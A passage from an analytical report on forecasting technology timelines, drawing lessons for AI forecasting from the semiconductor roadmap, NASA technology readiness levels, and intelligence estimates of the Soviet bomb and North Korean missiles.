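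The 2001 projection was based on the expected speed of transistors. Smaller transistors switch faster, and they kept getting faster after 2001, though more slowly than in the 1990s. The problem was the total heat they would generate.

The roadmap's own figures are enough to show this. Between 2001 and 2013, clock frequency was due to rise 11.5-fold and the number of transistors on a fast processor 16-fold. Suppose that the capacitance per transistor falls to a quarter, in line with the half-pitch, and that the same share of transistors switches in each cycle. With the voltage falling from 1.1 to 0.5 volts as planned, the power formula gives

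$$\frac{P_{2013}}{P_{2001}} \approx 11.5 \times 16 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{1.1}\right)^2 \approx 9.5$$

The same edition allowed power to rise only from 130 to 251 watts, less than double. With the 0.86 volts that chips actually needed in 2013, the ratio is about 28. Leakage would add to both figures.

So the clock forecast was inconsistent with the power forecast even if every voltage target was met. The working groups had seen the conflict. The design group calculated that within 15 years fast processors would exceed the power limits of their packages 25-fold, and it assigned designers to close the gap. The transistor group noted that transistor speed was due to rise by 17% a year, which was too slow for the planned circuits. The committee used its overall tables partly to expose inconsistencies between groups, but it left the clock row unchanged.

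The document included the cooling constraint, but the calculation behind the clock forecast left it out. Engineers could build faster transistors and could put more of them on a chip, but they couldn't do both at the planned rate and still cool the chip. A forecast based on a list of AI components could contain the same mistake if each component is achievable alone but together they need more computing power than a developer can afford.

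The practical power limit was even lower than 251 watts. IEEE reports that processors reached it by the mid-2000s, at 120 to 130 watts. Manufacturers could then no longer increase both the number of transistors and the clock speed, so they stopped increasing the clock speed. They used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, each running at a moderate frequency. This response to power limits had been proposed as early as 1989, twelve years before the forecast of 28.8 GHz.

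Several cores help only when a program can do several things at once, so general computing performance no longer doubled every two years. For work that divides easily into parallel parts, such as recognising objects in images, graphics processors later restored the 1990s pace of improvement. That kind of computing did not need faster clocks, so a forecast based on clock speed would have predicted good image recognition too late.

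### Did the forecasts make themselves come true?

The half-pitch forecasts may have been accurate because companies coordinated on them. If equipment suppliers build machines for the dates in the roadmap, and chip makers plan factories around those machines, the forecast may come true because people believed it. That would make the roadmap a useful plan but weak evidence that anyone can predict technology. Coordination was part of the roadmap's purpose, since it was meant to guide suppliers and shared research.

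Competition worked against this, though. Chip makers treated the published dates as targets to beat, and the 2001 editors complained that this quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. Publishing a date could make it wrong by spurring companies to beat it, and the chip generations of the late 1990s did arrive early.

The same committee also published targets for voltage, clock speed and wafer size to the same companies, and the industry missed them. Coordination was not enough when the physics was unfavourable or the investment didn't pay. It may still have been necessary for the successes, but there was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap to check this against.

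However, memory makers were already introducing a new generation every three years in the 1980s, before the roadmap. Someone who knew only that pace and the 130 nm chips of 2001 would have predicted about 32 nm for 2013, as the committee did. So the accuracy of the half-pitch forecast can be explained without coordination or the detailed tables of components.

Coordination probably had more effect on the replacement of old materials. In July 1998 researchers from the participating regions met in San Francisco and launched a programme to redesign the transistor. Major changes to the transistor had taken about 25 years, and the researchers wanted to cut that by more than half. High-κ insulators were in production nine years after the meeting, and FinFETs thirteen years after it. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway, because companies had strong reasons of their own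 to redesign the transistor.

### What the record is worth to a forecaster

IEEE judges the roadmaps favourably, crediting them with identifying problems early enough for researchers and suppliers to find solutions. Its main example is the redesign of the transistor. The judgement is partly a self-assessment, because Paolo Gargini, who chaired the 2020 roadmap's committee, had been one of the US members of the ITRS committee in 2013. IEEE also judges the roadmaps mainly by whether their warnings were useful, and treats the end of rising clock speeds as a choice the industry had to make rather than as a failed forecast.

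Some of that credit is due to the warnings. For estimating dates, the record shows only that, over 12 years, forecasters predicted one well-defined quantity to within about two years. The industry had been improving that quantity steadily for decades and kept investing heavily. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trend in a benchmark or time horizon, and those trends are much younger.

The roadmap is weaker evidence for deriving the date of a whole from its parts, because the committee chose the date of the whole first. When contributors dated particular technologies, they were usually two to nine years too early, and the 450 mm wafer had still not arrived in 2020. Those delays mostly did not hold up the smaller transistors that were supposed to depend on these technologies. The worrying finding for forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities is that "no known solution" was such a poor reason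 to expect a delay. However, chip makers had a strong financial incentive to find substitutes, and that incentive will exist for some AI components but not others.

The roadmap changed when smaller transistors no longer automatically led to better products. Phone makers and other designers of complete systems began setting requirements for chip manufacturers. In 2012 the ITRS organisers concluded that their approach had to change, and they made the 2013 edition the last in the old form. After a transitional version called ITRS 2.0, the work moved to IEEE in May 2016. The new roadmap starts from applications as well as components, so the needs of a whole system help determine which components it lists.

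## Technology readiness levels in space and defence programmes

The colours in the chip roadmap recorded whether engineers knew how to meet a requirement, but not how far they had got in building something that met it. NASA grades that progress with technology readiness levels (TRLs). It introduced the scale in the 1980s with seven levels and later extended it to nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. The US Department of Defense uses it too. In brief, the levels are:

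1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principle.
2. They have worked out a possible application.
3. Experiments or analysis show that the critical function can work.
4. A component or a rough assembly works in the laboratory.
5. It works in a relevant environment, meaning one that reproduces the conditions that matter.
6. A prototype of a system or subsystem works in a relevant environment.
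7. A prototype works in space or, for a weapon, in the field.
8. The finished system has passed its qualification tests.
9. The system has worked on a real mission.

### How an assessment works

Assessors first identify the critical technologies. Under the Defense Department definition given in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a technology is critical if the system depends on it to meet a requirement and the technology or its application is either new or a major technical risk. They then rate each one by the most demanding test it has passed, and compare the rating with the level the programme requires. NASA generally wants level 6 before full development of a spacecraft begins. GAO wants level 7 for most weapons, but accepts level 6 for satellites because realistic tests in space are difficult.

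A technology's readiness level applies only to a particular use. The James Webb Space Telescope needed a cooler to bring one instrument down to about 6 degrees above absolute zero. Similar coolers were already at level 9, but for temperatures of 50 to 80 degrees above absolute zero (Decker 2008, *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum*). Webb also needed the coldest point to be more than ten metres from the machinery. No existing flight cooler could do that, so the cooler became one of Webb's ten critical technologies.

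### Slippage in 28 NASA programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, measured how late programmes finished when they started at different levels. For 28 NASA programmes, they compared the duration estimated at the start with the actual duration, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the estimate. They then fitted one curve to the average slippage at each level $L$ and another to the worst:

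$$\text{mean} = 8.29\,e^{-0.56L}, \qquad \text{maximum} = 20.47\,e^{-0.57L}$$

| Level at start | Mean slippage, observed | Mean slippage, fitted | Maximum slippage, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

On the fitted curve, each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%, but the spread is wide. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues were surprised to see this at levels 4 and 5. They suspected that those programmes had started with generous schedules, but had no data to check.

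The average observed slippage implies that a programme with a five-year plan will take 8.9 years if it starts at level 4 and 6.0 years if it starts at level 6. Managers who want an 80% chance of meeting their date also need to allow for the spread. Dubos and colleagues assumed that slippage is normally distributed around the fitted mean, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. On that assumption, managers should promise 11.6 years at level 4 and 7.1 at level 6. The fitted worst cases are 15.5 and 8.3 years, and the best case is about five years at either level.

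These figures look more precise than they are. With about six programmes at each level, the level 4 average is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The gap between levels 4 and 6 is probably real, but the data don't show whether levels 6 and 7 differ. The normal distribution is also an assumption, because the sample was too small to establish the true distribution.

Dubos and colleagues calculated each programme's level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by their share of the cost, and rounding down, so that 4.62 became 4. They argued that cheap components rarely hold up a schedule. But suppose a satellite has 95% of its budget in parts at level 8 and 5% in a new sensor at level 3. Its score is 7.75, which rounds down to 7, and the curve predicts 16% slippage. If the satellite is useless without the sensor, its launch date depends on a component with only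 5% of the weight in the average.

### Conrow's criticism

Dubos and colleagues reported that their curve accounted for 94% of the variation in mean slippage, but warned against making too much of this because the sample was small. Averaging removes most of the differences between programmes at the same level, so a curve can fit the averages closely and still predict the slippage of any one programme poorly.

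*Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) re-examined the same sample. According to *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014), Conrow's regression explained only 26% of the variation in schedule change. In earlier work, Conrow had repeated Dubos and colleagues' calculations with a correction for the small number of data points, and obtained 52% in one case and 2% in another.

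The two results are compatible if low readiness makes delay more likely but other factors mostly determine its length. Dubos and colleagues suggest the system's complexity and the manager's experience as two such factors. A forecaster can therefore take low readiness as a reason to expect a delay and widen the range of dates, but should not apply 78% as a correction to every plan.

### Why the levels do not give dates

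The numbers on the scale are ordinal, so they rank technologies by readiness without measuring how far apart they are. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that the letters A to I would do just as well. A technology at level 6 is not twice as ready as one at level 3, and the definitions don't make the step from 3 to 4 equal to the step from 6 to 7. Averaging levels, as Dubos and colleagues did, therefore has no clear mathematical meaning. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the lowest level among the components might be a better summary, and that a proper analysis would use the project's structure to find its critical path.

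The time needed for the same step also varies widely between technologies. El-Khoury and Kenley used interview data on 19 aeronautical technologies at NASA. The median time from level 5 to level 6 was one year, but one technology took about five weeks and the tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel for forward flight, took 22 years. The standard deviation of the time remaining to level 9 was more than ten years for a technology that had not yet reached level 6, and 5.6 years for one at level 6.

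Technologies that moved quickly through the first steps tended to keep doing so up to level 5, but the times for the steps after level 6 had little to do with the early ones. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this may be because the work passes at that point from a research laboratory to the people building an operational system. The pattern is tentative, because fewer than about a dozen technologies had data for the late steps. The sample also left out every technology that had stalled before level 6, which makes progress look more certain than it was.

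Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, tried to measure the size of each step between levels. They matched the levels to formal reviews in recent NASA missions and used spending between reviews as the measure. The levels followed an S-shaped curve, with the largest steps between 6 and 8. Conrow had earlier asked experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels, and fitted the formula $0.346 + 0.012L^3$ to their answers. The formula puts level 6 at 2.9 on a scale where level 9 is about 9, and makes the step from 8 to 9 the largest. The two calibrations, one based on spending and the other on expert opinion, differ on which step is largest, but both put much of the distance after level 6, when NASA normally considers a technology ready for development.

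A technology readiness level records what engineers have achieved, but the date a technology will be ready depends on the work that remains. In its handbook for systems engineers, NASA therefore rates the maturity of each technology first and then separately estimates how difficult it will be to advance. The difficulty estimate provides most of the information about dates, and it relies on the judgement of experts in the technology.

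Past projects could inform that judgement, but comparable ones are hard to find. In *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, Reeves, Kayat and Lim list what an analyst would need to know about each past project: whether it had enough money or only enough to keep going until more arrived, whether the technology was meant for a particular vehicle or its developers only hoped to find a use for it, and whether it made the vehicle possible or merely improved it. For something like a lunar habitat, which nobody has built, they propose using stand-ins such as Arctic and undersea research stations.

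### Mature and immature starts

GAO has argued since 1999 that programmes should finish developing their technologies before they start developing a product. Its latest weapons assessment, published in July 2026, covers a fast-track route meant to deliver a prototype or a usable system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it had immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Of eight such programmes still on the fast track, seven still have immature technologies.

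GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. Two hypersonic missile programmes with immature technologies have put off leaving the fast track by at least a year. Managers of another 11 programmes did not identify any critical technologies at the start. In one of these, the XM30 combat vehicle, the Army identified the critical technologies seven years after putting the programme on the fast track, and several turned out to be immature.

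These are counts and examples, and GAO does not estimate how much delay immaturity caused. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, so it would probably have been quicker to build than a hypersonic missile regardless of the rules. Managers also tend to choose immature technologies for the most ambitious systems, so the effects of immaturity and ambition are hard to separate.

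NASA's experience supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. Its Mars Science Laboratory mission, which carried the Curiosity rover, reached its preliminary design review in 2006 with all seven critical technologies immature. A year later, engineers had replaced three with backups, and two of the seven were still immature, according to GAO's *Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects* (2009). The planned heat shield material had flown before, but it failed in testing for this mission, and the switch to a less mature material delayed the heat shield by nine months. Late motors, electronics and software then made the project miss its 2009 launch. Good launch opportunities for Mars come every 26 months, so the launch slipped by about two years.

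NASA has since become stricter. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* found that nine of the 11 projects reporting critical technologies in 2024 had brought them to level 6 by their preliminary design review. GAO's *Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) found that only two of 18 projects in development had new delays over the previous year, totalling two months. Maturing technologies earlier may have contributed, but NASA also changed its cost estimating and management over the same period.

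### The integration gap and the Webb telescope

NASA warns that a system whose parts are all at level 6 is not itself at level 6 until engineers have assembled the parts and tested them as a unit. At NASA, most of that work normally comes after the technologies pass their level 6 assessment. Levels 7 to 9 are part of developing the spacecraft, so the level 6 assessment marks roughly the start of the integration gap.

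The Kepler space telescope shows that the gap can cause delays even when a project uses no new technology. Its managers identified no critical technologies, because every part was of a type that had already flown. By early 2009 its launch was nine months behind schedule and its development costs had risen by 25%. The contractor admitted that it had underestimated the work of adapting the parts to a new and complex instrument. A budget cut in 2005 had also contributed.

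Webb is the more striking case because NASA took the advice about maturity seriously. The project had been about to enter development with immature technologies when its estimated cost rose from $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and its schedule slipped by two years. NASA's new plan in 2006 was to finish the critical technologies first. These included the cooler, the mirror, the detectors, the sunshield's coated membrane and the software for aligning the mirror's segments.

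An outside team reviewed all ten technologies in January 2007. According to Decker, then the project's deputy programme manager, the team's April report confirmed that all had reached level 6. GAO instead reported that nine were mature at the January review and that the cooler matured later. Either way, all ten were ready before NASA approved the start of the building phase in July 2008, with launch due in June 2013. GAO's 2009 assessment listed no current challenges for Webb under its standard headings, which included technology maturity and design stability.

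The James Webb Space Telescope launched on 25 December 2021. Measured from July 2008, the work was planned to take just under five years and took almost thirteen and a half, a slippage of about 170%. Dubos and colleagues' worst-case curve gives a slippage of 67% at technology readiness level 6.

Funding problems caused some of the delay. Before 2009, independent reviewers had told NASA that the project's reserves were too small and would arrive too late. In 2010 another independent panel blamed the project's problems on poor budgeting and management, and NASA later moved the launch to 2018. The cooler also ran more than a year late, although reviewers had accepted it at level 6.

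Later delays arose largely while engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft. Technicians damaged thruster valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. The sunshield tore during practice deployments, and screws and washers came loose from its cover in a test that imitated the noise of launch. The 2007 review had covered the sunshield's membrane, and that material was ready. The sunshield's problems arose in the full structure, which was the size of a tennis court and had to fold into a rocket and open again without snagging. GAO's 2009 assessment had mentioned the reviewers' concern that the project did not plan to test the sunshield at the highest level of assembly in the cold vacuum chamber.

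Webb's integration gap in the formula for component forecasts was about 14 years, while NASA had planned for five or six. Merge bias cannot explain the difference, since the components' dates were already known. Webb shows that the integration gap can be the largest term in a forecast, and that knowing when the components were ready may do little to reduce uncertainty about it. But one telescope cannot show how long such gaps usually are, and Webb was unusual because it had to work without repair a million miles from Earth.

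Integration can also involve more than one system. Reeves and colleagues describe how NASA's Orion capsule and the Ares I rocket meant to carry it depended on each other, so that a delay to either could hold up the other. A programme that falls behind may also take money from other programmes and slow them down.

### Rating the connections

Engineers have tried to put integration on a scale of its own. Integration readiness levels rate each connection between two components, from 1, where engineers have identified the interface, to 9, where it has worked on a real mission. Brian Sauser and colleagues combined the two scales into a system readiness level. In the usual version, the score for component $i$ is

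$$S_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j \frac{I_{ij}}{9}\cdot\frac{T_j}{9}$$

where $T_j$ is the readiness level of component $j$, $I_{ij}$ the integration level of its connection with component $i$, and $n_i$ the number of terms in the sum. A component's connection with itself counts as 9. The score for the system is the average over its components.

A system of two level 6 components scores 0.67 if their connection is at level 9, but only 0.41 if it is at level 2. The second score is lower than the 0.44 for two level 4 components with a fully proven connection. The calculation highlights the work of connecting components, which a list of components leaves out. There can be a lot of this work, since ten components have up to 45 connections between pairs.

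The score has the same weakness as Dubos and colleagues' average, but to a greater degree, because it multiplies one set of ordinal numbers by another. El-Khoury and Kenley add that it ignores how critical each component is. Converting a score of 0.41 into a completion date would require a record of how long systems with that score took to finish. The individual ratings are probably more useful than the total, since a manager can see from them which connections nobody has tested.

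### Readiness levels for AI

At least two groups have adapted the scale to AI. *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) rates AI technologies separately for different degrees of generality. A system can be at level 9 for a narrow task and much lower for a broad version of it, just as Webb's type of cooler was at level 9 for warmer temperatures but not for the colder ones Webb needed. A forecaster who reads that AI "can write exploits" or "can plan experiments" would need to ask how wide a range of cases the claim covers.

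*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) gives developers a sequence of reviews from early research to deployment. A project can return to an earlier level when a later review exposes a problem, for instance in its data. El-Khoury and Kenley note that the original scale instead assumes that a technology passes through every level in order. Both schemes help people describe how mature a system is, but neither includes a record of how long AI systems spend at each level, which a forecaster would need to derive dates from the levels.

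Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could still use the scale's distinction between test environments. A model that finds a software flaw in an isolated exercise is at roughly level 4, and one that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network is closer to level 6. Testers usually have to stop there because a real attack would be illegal and harmful. Satellite builders face a similar limit, since they cannot easily test a prototype in orbit.

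However, the threshold for harm may be lower than the threshold for a product. NASA needed Webb to work the first time because nobody could go and fix it. A criminal whose AI agent fails at nine out of ten break-ins can try again, and may not need anything close to level 9. Software developers can also test a new combination of parts within hours and copy the result at almost no cost. The integration gap could therefore be far shorter for an AI hacking tool than for a spacecraft. The case for a short gap is weaker for a biological weapon, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

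## Intelligence estimates of the Soviet bomb and North Korean missiles

Unlike NASA's reviewers, who can inspect the hardware they rate, intelligence analysts have to judge a rival's progress on a weapon while the rival hides most of the parts. Anyone forecasting AI capabilities from outside the companies that develop them has a similar problem.

### The dates for a Soviet bomb

The US government's first forecast of a Soviet atomic bomb took up one paragraph of a broader report on Soviet weapons in October 1946. The office that wrote it became part of the new CIA in 1947 and regularly returned to the question. A CIA historian, Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how its answers changed:

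| Estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The earliest date in every estimate was too late, by ten months in the last estimate, and the most probable date was nearly four years too late. Three years of analysis had made the forecast worse by shifting it towards the later end of the original range. Burr (2009), a collection of declassified documents, shows that CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

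The analysts had meant to err toward predicting a Soviet bomb too early. In a covering memo to the July 1949 estimate, the State Department official Gordon Arneson explained that military planners used these figures and gave safety high priority. The analysts had therefore assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

Giving two dates without probabilities also made the forecast hard to score. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the forecast was off by only "a few months", counting from mid-1950. The chairman then read the 1953 date aloud, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Even the director's reading was generous, because in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948) he had told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which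 a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible".

British intelligence came closer, expecting a Soviet bomb by January 1951. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project that built the American bomb, did much worse, predicting that it would take 20 years. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, he doubted that Soviet industry could give the scientists the support they needed.

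### An arrival that nobody noticed

The earliest dates for a Soviet bomb came from an analogy with the American project. The United States started its first experimental reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, 31 months later. In June 1947 the analysts thought that the Soviets had at best just reached the American position of December 1942. If the Soviets then matched the American pace, which the analysts called the worst case, they would have a bomb 31 months later, in January 1950.

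The interval was about right, but the starting date was wrong. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, writes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the first Soviet reactor actually started on 25 December 1946. Thirty-one months from then is late July 1949, about a month before the test.

Steury argues that American experience did not provide a valid timetable for the Soviets. They had spies, German scientists and published American reports, and they knew that a bomb would work. These advantages were real, but judging by the arithmetic, disadvantages such as poor ore and war damage roughly cancelled them out. The close match may be partly luck. Still, the error in the earliest date is about what one would expect from analysts who had missed the arrival of a component.

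In February 1947 the Soviets sent a German supplier new purity requirements that were much more realistic than the theoretical ones they had issued in November. Lowenhaupt later realised that the change reflected experience with a working reactor, but at the time he and his colleagues attributed it to a smaller experiment.

### The uranium shortage

The most probable date depended on how much the Soviets would fall behind the American pace. The method Lowenhaupt describes resembles the one the Polaris planners used a decade later. Army engineers in his group were used to working out the minimum time for each task and then judging the likely slippage. The scientists looked for bottlenecks, and the most important one seemed to be uranium.

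The United States and Britain controlled most of the known high-grade ore, which contained at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that the Soviets could use to process their ore. Steury thinks confidence in this blockade probably explains why the expected date moved to 1953.

The analysts were right that the Soviet Union had started with very little uranium. Soviet scientists had found no promising deposits by the time Germany invaded in 1941 (Mellor, 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). In spring 1945 the secret police, who by then ran the mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore.

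However, a shortage of uranium limits the number of bombs a country can build more than it delays the first one. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 435 tons of uranium. The first experimental reactor took 46 tons and the first production reactor took 150 tons (Oleynikov, 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*). So by the analysts' own estimate, the Soviets had more than twice the uranium they needed to load both reactors.

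The CIA could have noticed this in 1948, when geologists persuaded it that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. Hillenkoetter told Truman that the agency had therefore raised its estimate of bomb production. But the agency did not change its dates for the first bomb. If a lack of uranium was holding up the first bomb, larger reserves should have brought the date forward. If it was not, the shortage was a poor reason for expecting the bomb as late as 1953.

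Better evidence about uranium came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that the plant had begun making large quantities of calcium for the Soviets. Very pure calcium is useful for producing uranium metal. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of it a month, while American companies made three to five tons of calcium a year. Western agents later obtained the plant's shipping records, and one set showed three railway wagons of calcium going to a Soviet uranium factory near Moscow.

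In June 1947, the analysts inferred from the calcium orders that the Soviets planned two large reactors. They noted that known ore reserves could not supply a project of that size, but they kept their ore figures and judged that the project was going badly. Lowenhaupt, looking back, calls this hubris. No one had considered that the Soviet planners might know what they were doing and that the ore estimate might be too low.

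By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium. The estimate from ore was 850 tons, with a maximum of 1,320. The ore estimate included only sources that Western analysts knew about, so it was closer to a minimum than to a best guess. The calcium orders were evidence of how much uranium the Soviets expected to have. Similarly, outsiders who can't see what an AI company has developed may learn something from how much computing hardware it is buying.

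### Hidden and borrowed components

The experimental reactor was a hidden component, meaning one that already exists but that outsiders can't see. Uranium deposits in the Ural Mountains, which the Soviets were mining by 1946, were another. Steury found that Western analysts knew the Soviets were prospecting but had no direct evidence of these deposits.

Hidden components can also lead forecasters to focus too much on the wrong route. The reactors the Soviets needed use either heavy water or very pure graphite. In July 1949 the analysts had definite proof of a large heavy water programme, but "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. They calculated that heavy water alone could not give the Soviets a bomb before mid-1951. They sensibly did not rule out graphite, and kept mid-1950 as the earliest date.

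The Soviets made the plutonium for their first test in a graphite reactor in the Urals, as Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* confirms, and they had no heavy water reactor running until 1951. In October 1949, CIA analysts worked backwards from the explosion and concluded in *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) that a production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. Most of the components they had been able to see were for the slower heavy water route.

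The Soviets also borrowed some components from other countries instead of developing them. In late 1942 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, studied more than 200 intelligence reports on the American programme. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. In July 1950, months after Britain had arrested the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, the CIA's analysts still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from espionage.

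Much of the early uranium also came from abroad. In 1945 the Soviet physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin searched occupied Germany for a stock of uranium that a trading company had hidden. Soviet counterintelligence interrogated one of the company's managers and learned that the stock was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns with that name, and in the last one they searched, the physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in the warehouse of a leather factory. In total, Soviet teams took about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought this had saved a year.

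These savings can't simply be added together, because a stolen design and uranium are each of little use without the other. But either saving could account for the analysts' ten-month error in the earliest date.

By 1949 the analysts had discovered the largest foreign source of Soviet uranium ore. They estimated that the Soviets were obtaining 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, including 470 to 700 tons from other countries, mainly East Germany and Czechoslovakia. This makes it harder to defend their leaving the forecast date for the Soviet bomb at 1953.

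The Soviet government also wanted a bomb badly enough to mine ore that was uneconomic by Western standards, and it accepted costs and dangers that would have stopped an ordinary mining company. In 1940, extracting uranium from the country's poor ores cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal. The secret police later used prisoners to mine the uranium.

American analysts did allow for lower Soviet standards when they estimated the size of the arsenal. They thought the shortage of uranium would make the Soviets more willing than the Americans had been to run their reactors in a riskier way that produced more plutonium. Arneson wrote that without this assumption, their maximum estimate for the Soviet stockpile in 1957 could fall by as much as half. But this did not lead them to reconsider whether poor ore would delay the first bomb.

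Although the forecast failed, the US detected the Soviet test. By spring 1949 the US Air Force was routinely flying aircraft with filters that could catch radioactive dust from a nuclear test. The first 111 alerts from its detection system had natural causes such as earthquakes, and the 112th, on 3 September, came from the Soviet bomb. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, early reports about German scientists in the Soviet Union had encouraged the Air Force to start watching two years before anyone expected a test. The system could detect a bomb only after it exploded, so it gave no advance warning, but it kept a wrong forecast from misleading the government for long.

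### The argument about long-range missiles

In the 1990s, the intelligence agencies faced a similar question about smaller countries. In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1995, they judged that no country apart from the major nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. Many Republicans in Congress thought the estimate was complacent. Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, to examine the threat. Arms Control Today noted that the commission's job did not include recommending a response.

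The nine members of the Rumsfeld Commission reported unanimously in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could each cause "major destruction" in the United States roughly five years after deciding to acquire the means. Their estimate for Iraq was ten years. They added that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years.

The commissioners thought the agencies were wrong to expect new missile powers to repeat the American and Soviet sequence of steps. Those two countries had built large numbers of accurate, reliable missiles and tested them many times. A country that only wanted to threaten a city could skip much of this work by buying technology and expertise abroad and accepting missiles that were less accurate and more likely to fail. In the component formula, this adds a route with lower standards, which can make the forecast date earlier but not later.

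The commissioners' five-year estimate described what a country could do rather than what it would probably do. In testimony published by Iran Watch, one commissioner said they had requested technical work on what was possible and on various approaches to missile development.

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to put a small satellite into orbit. The launch still showed that North Korea could build a rocket with several stages, an ability that is an important component of building an intercontinental missile. The rocket consisted largely of smaller missiles descended from a Soviet design, so it also fitted the commissioners' point about borrowed technology. At an event recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, where three of the commissioners spoke, the host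 listed the launch among the events that had "validated" the threat.

### Judging both missile forecasts

North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017, nearly 19 years after that launch. The missile could probably have reached Alaska, a state the 1995 estimate had left out. That November, North Korea tested a larger missile that appeared able to reach the whole United States.

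The 1995 forecast was therefore correct, with more than six years to spare. It would still be correct if we counted the rocket that put a North Korean satellite into orbit in December 2012, after the 15 years had ended. A stricter critic might count that rocket because similar technology can carry a warhead.

The Commission's forecast did much worse on the most natural reading. The Commission described North Korea and Iran as already pursuing missiles that could threaten US territory, so the five years it allowed them would have ended in about 2003. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, and Iran had not tested one by then. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". Iraq is not a fair test, because the United States invaded it five years into the ten that the Commission had allowed.

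A forecast can't be wrong if its starting point can be moved to fit the result. A defender of the five-year forecast could say that the five years began with a decision to build the missile, and that nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders made one. If they decided around April 2012, when North Korea paraded what looked like a mobile intercontinental missile, five years was almost exactly right. But the commissioners' own description of North Korea's efforts in 1998 makes such a late decision hard to accept.

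Diplomacy is a better explanation for the forecast's error, but only a partial one. After talks with the United States in 1999, North Korea suspended its long-range missile tests. Its next long-range launch was in July 2006, and the missile failed in less than a minute. Even if the pause delayed the programme by the full seven years, the forecast was still about seven years too early.

The Commission was right that North Korea would accept lower standards for testing its missiles. Kim Jong Un declared the country's nuclear force complete after only three flights of intercontinental missiles, all in 2017, and the US military would not accept a new missile after so few tests. But lower standards mainly shorten the work that follows a first success. North Korea still had to build engines powerful enough for the distance and get all the stages to work together once, and the Commission underestimated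 how long that would take.

The 1995 estimate's success is weak evidence for its reasoning. North Korea did take the sort of route that critics had accused the agencies of neglecting, but it moved slowly enough that the estimated date was still right.

The amount of effort behind each programme probably explains much of the difference between the Soviet and North Korean cases. Stalin gave the bomb top priority and could take uranium and scientists from half of Europe. North Korea was a poor country coming out of a famine, and it stopped testing missiles for years at a time. The chip makers and the leading AI companies are closer to the Soviet case. The North Korean record may be a better guide to small groups trying to build something dangerous with borrowed AI tools, because the tools can make the work easier without providing the people and money to finish it.

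## Earlier AI forecasts whose prerequisites were bypassed

Western analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb partly because they could not see its components. AI researchers forecasting their own field have a different problem. They don't know for certain which components a capability needs, because nobody has yet built a system that has it. More than once, researchers have called a component necessary and a system has later succeeded without it. Such a component is a false prerequisite. The new kind of lithography that chip makers expected to need for 45 nm chips was one, but AI has clearer examples.

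### A ten-year plan for machine intelligence

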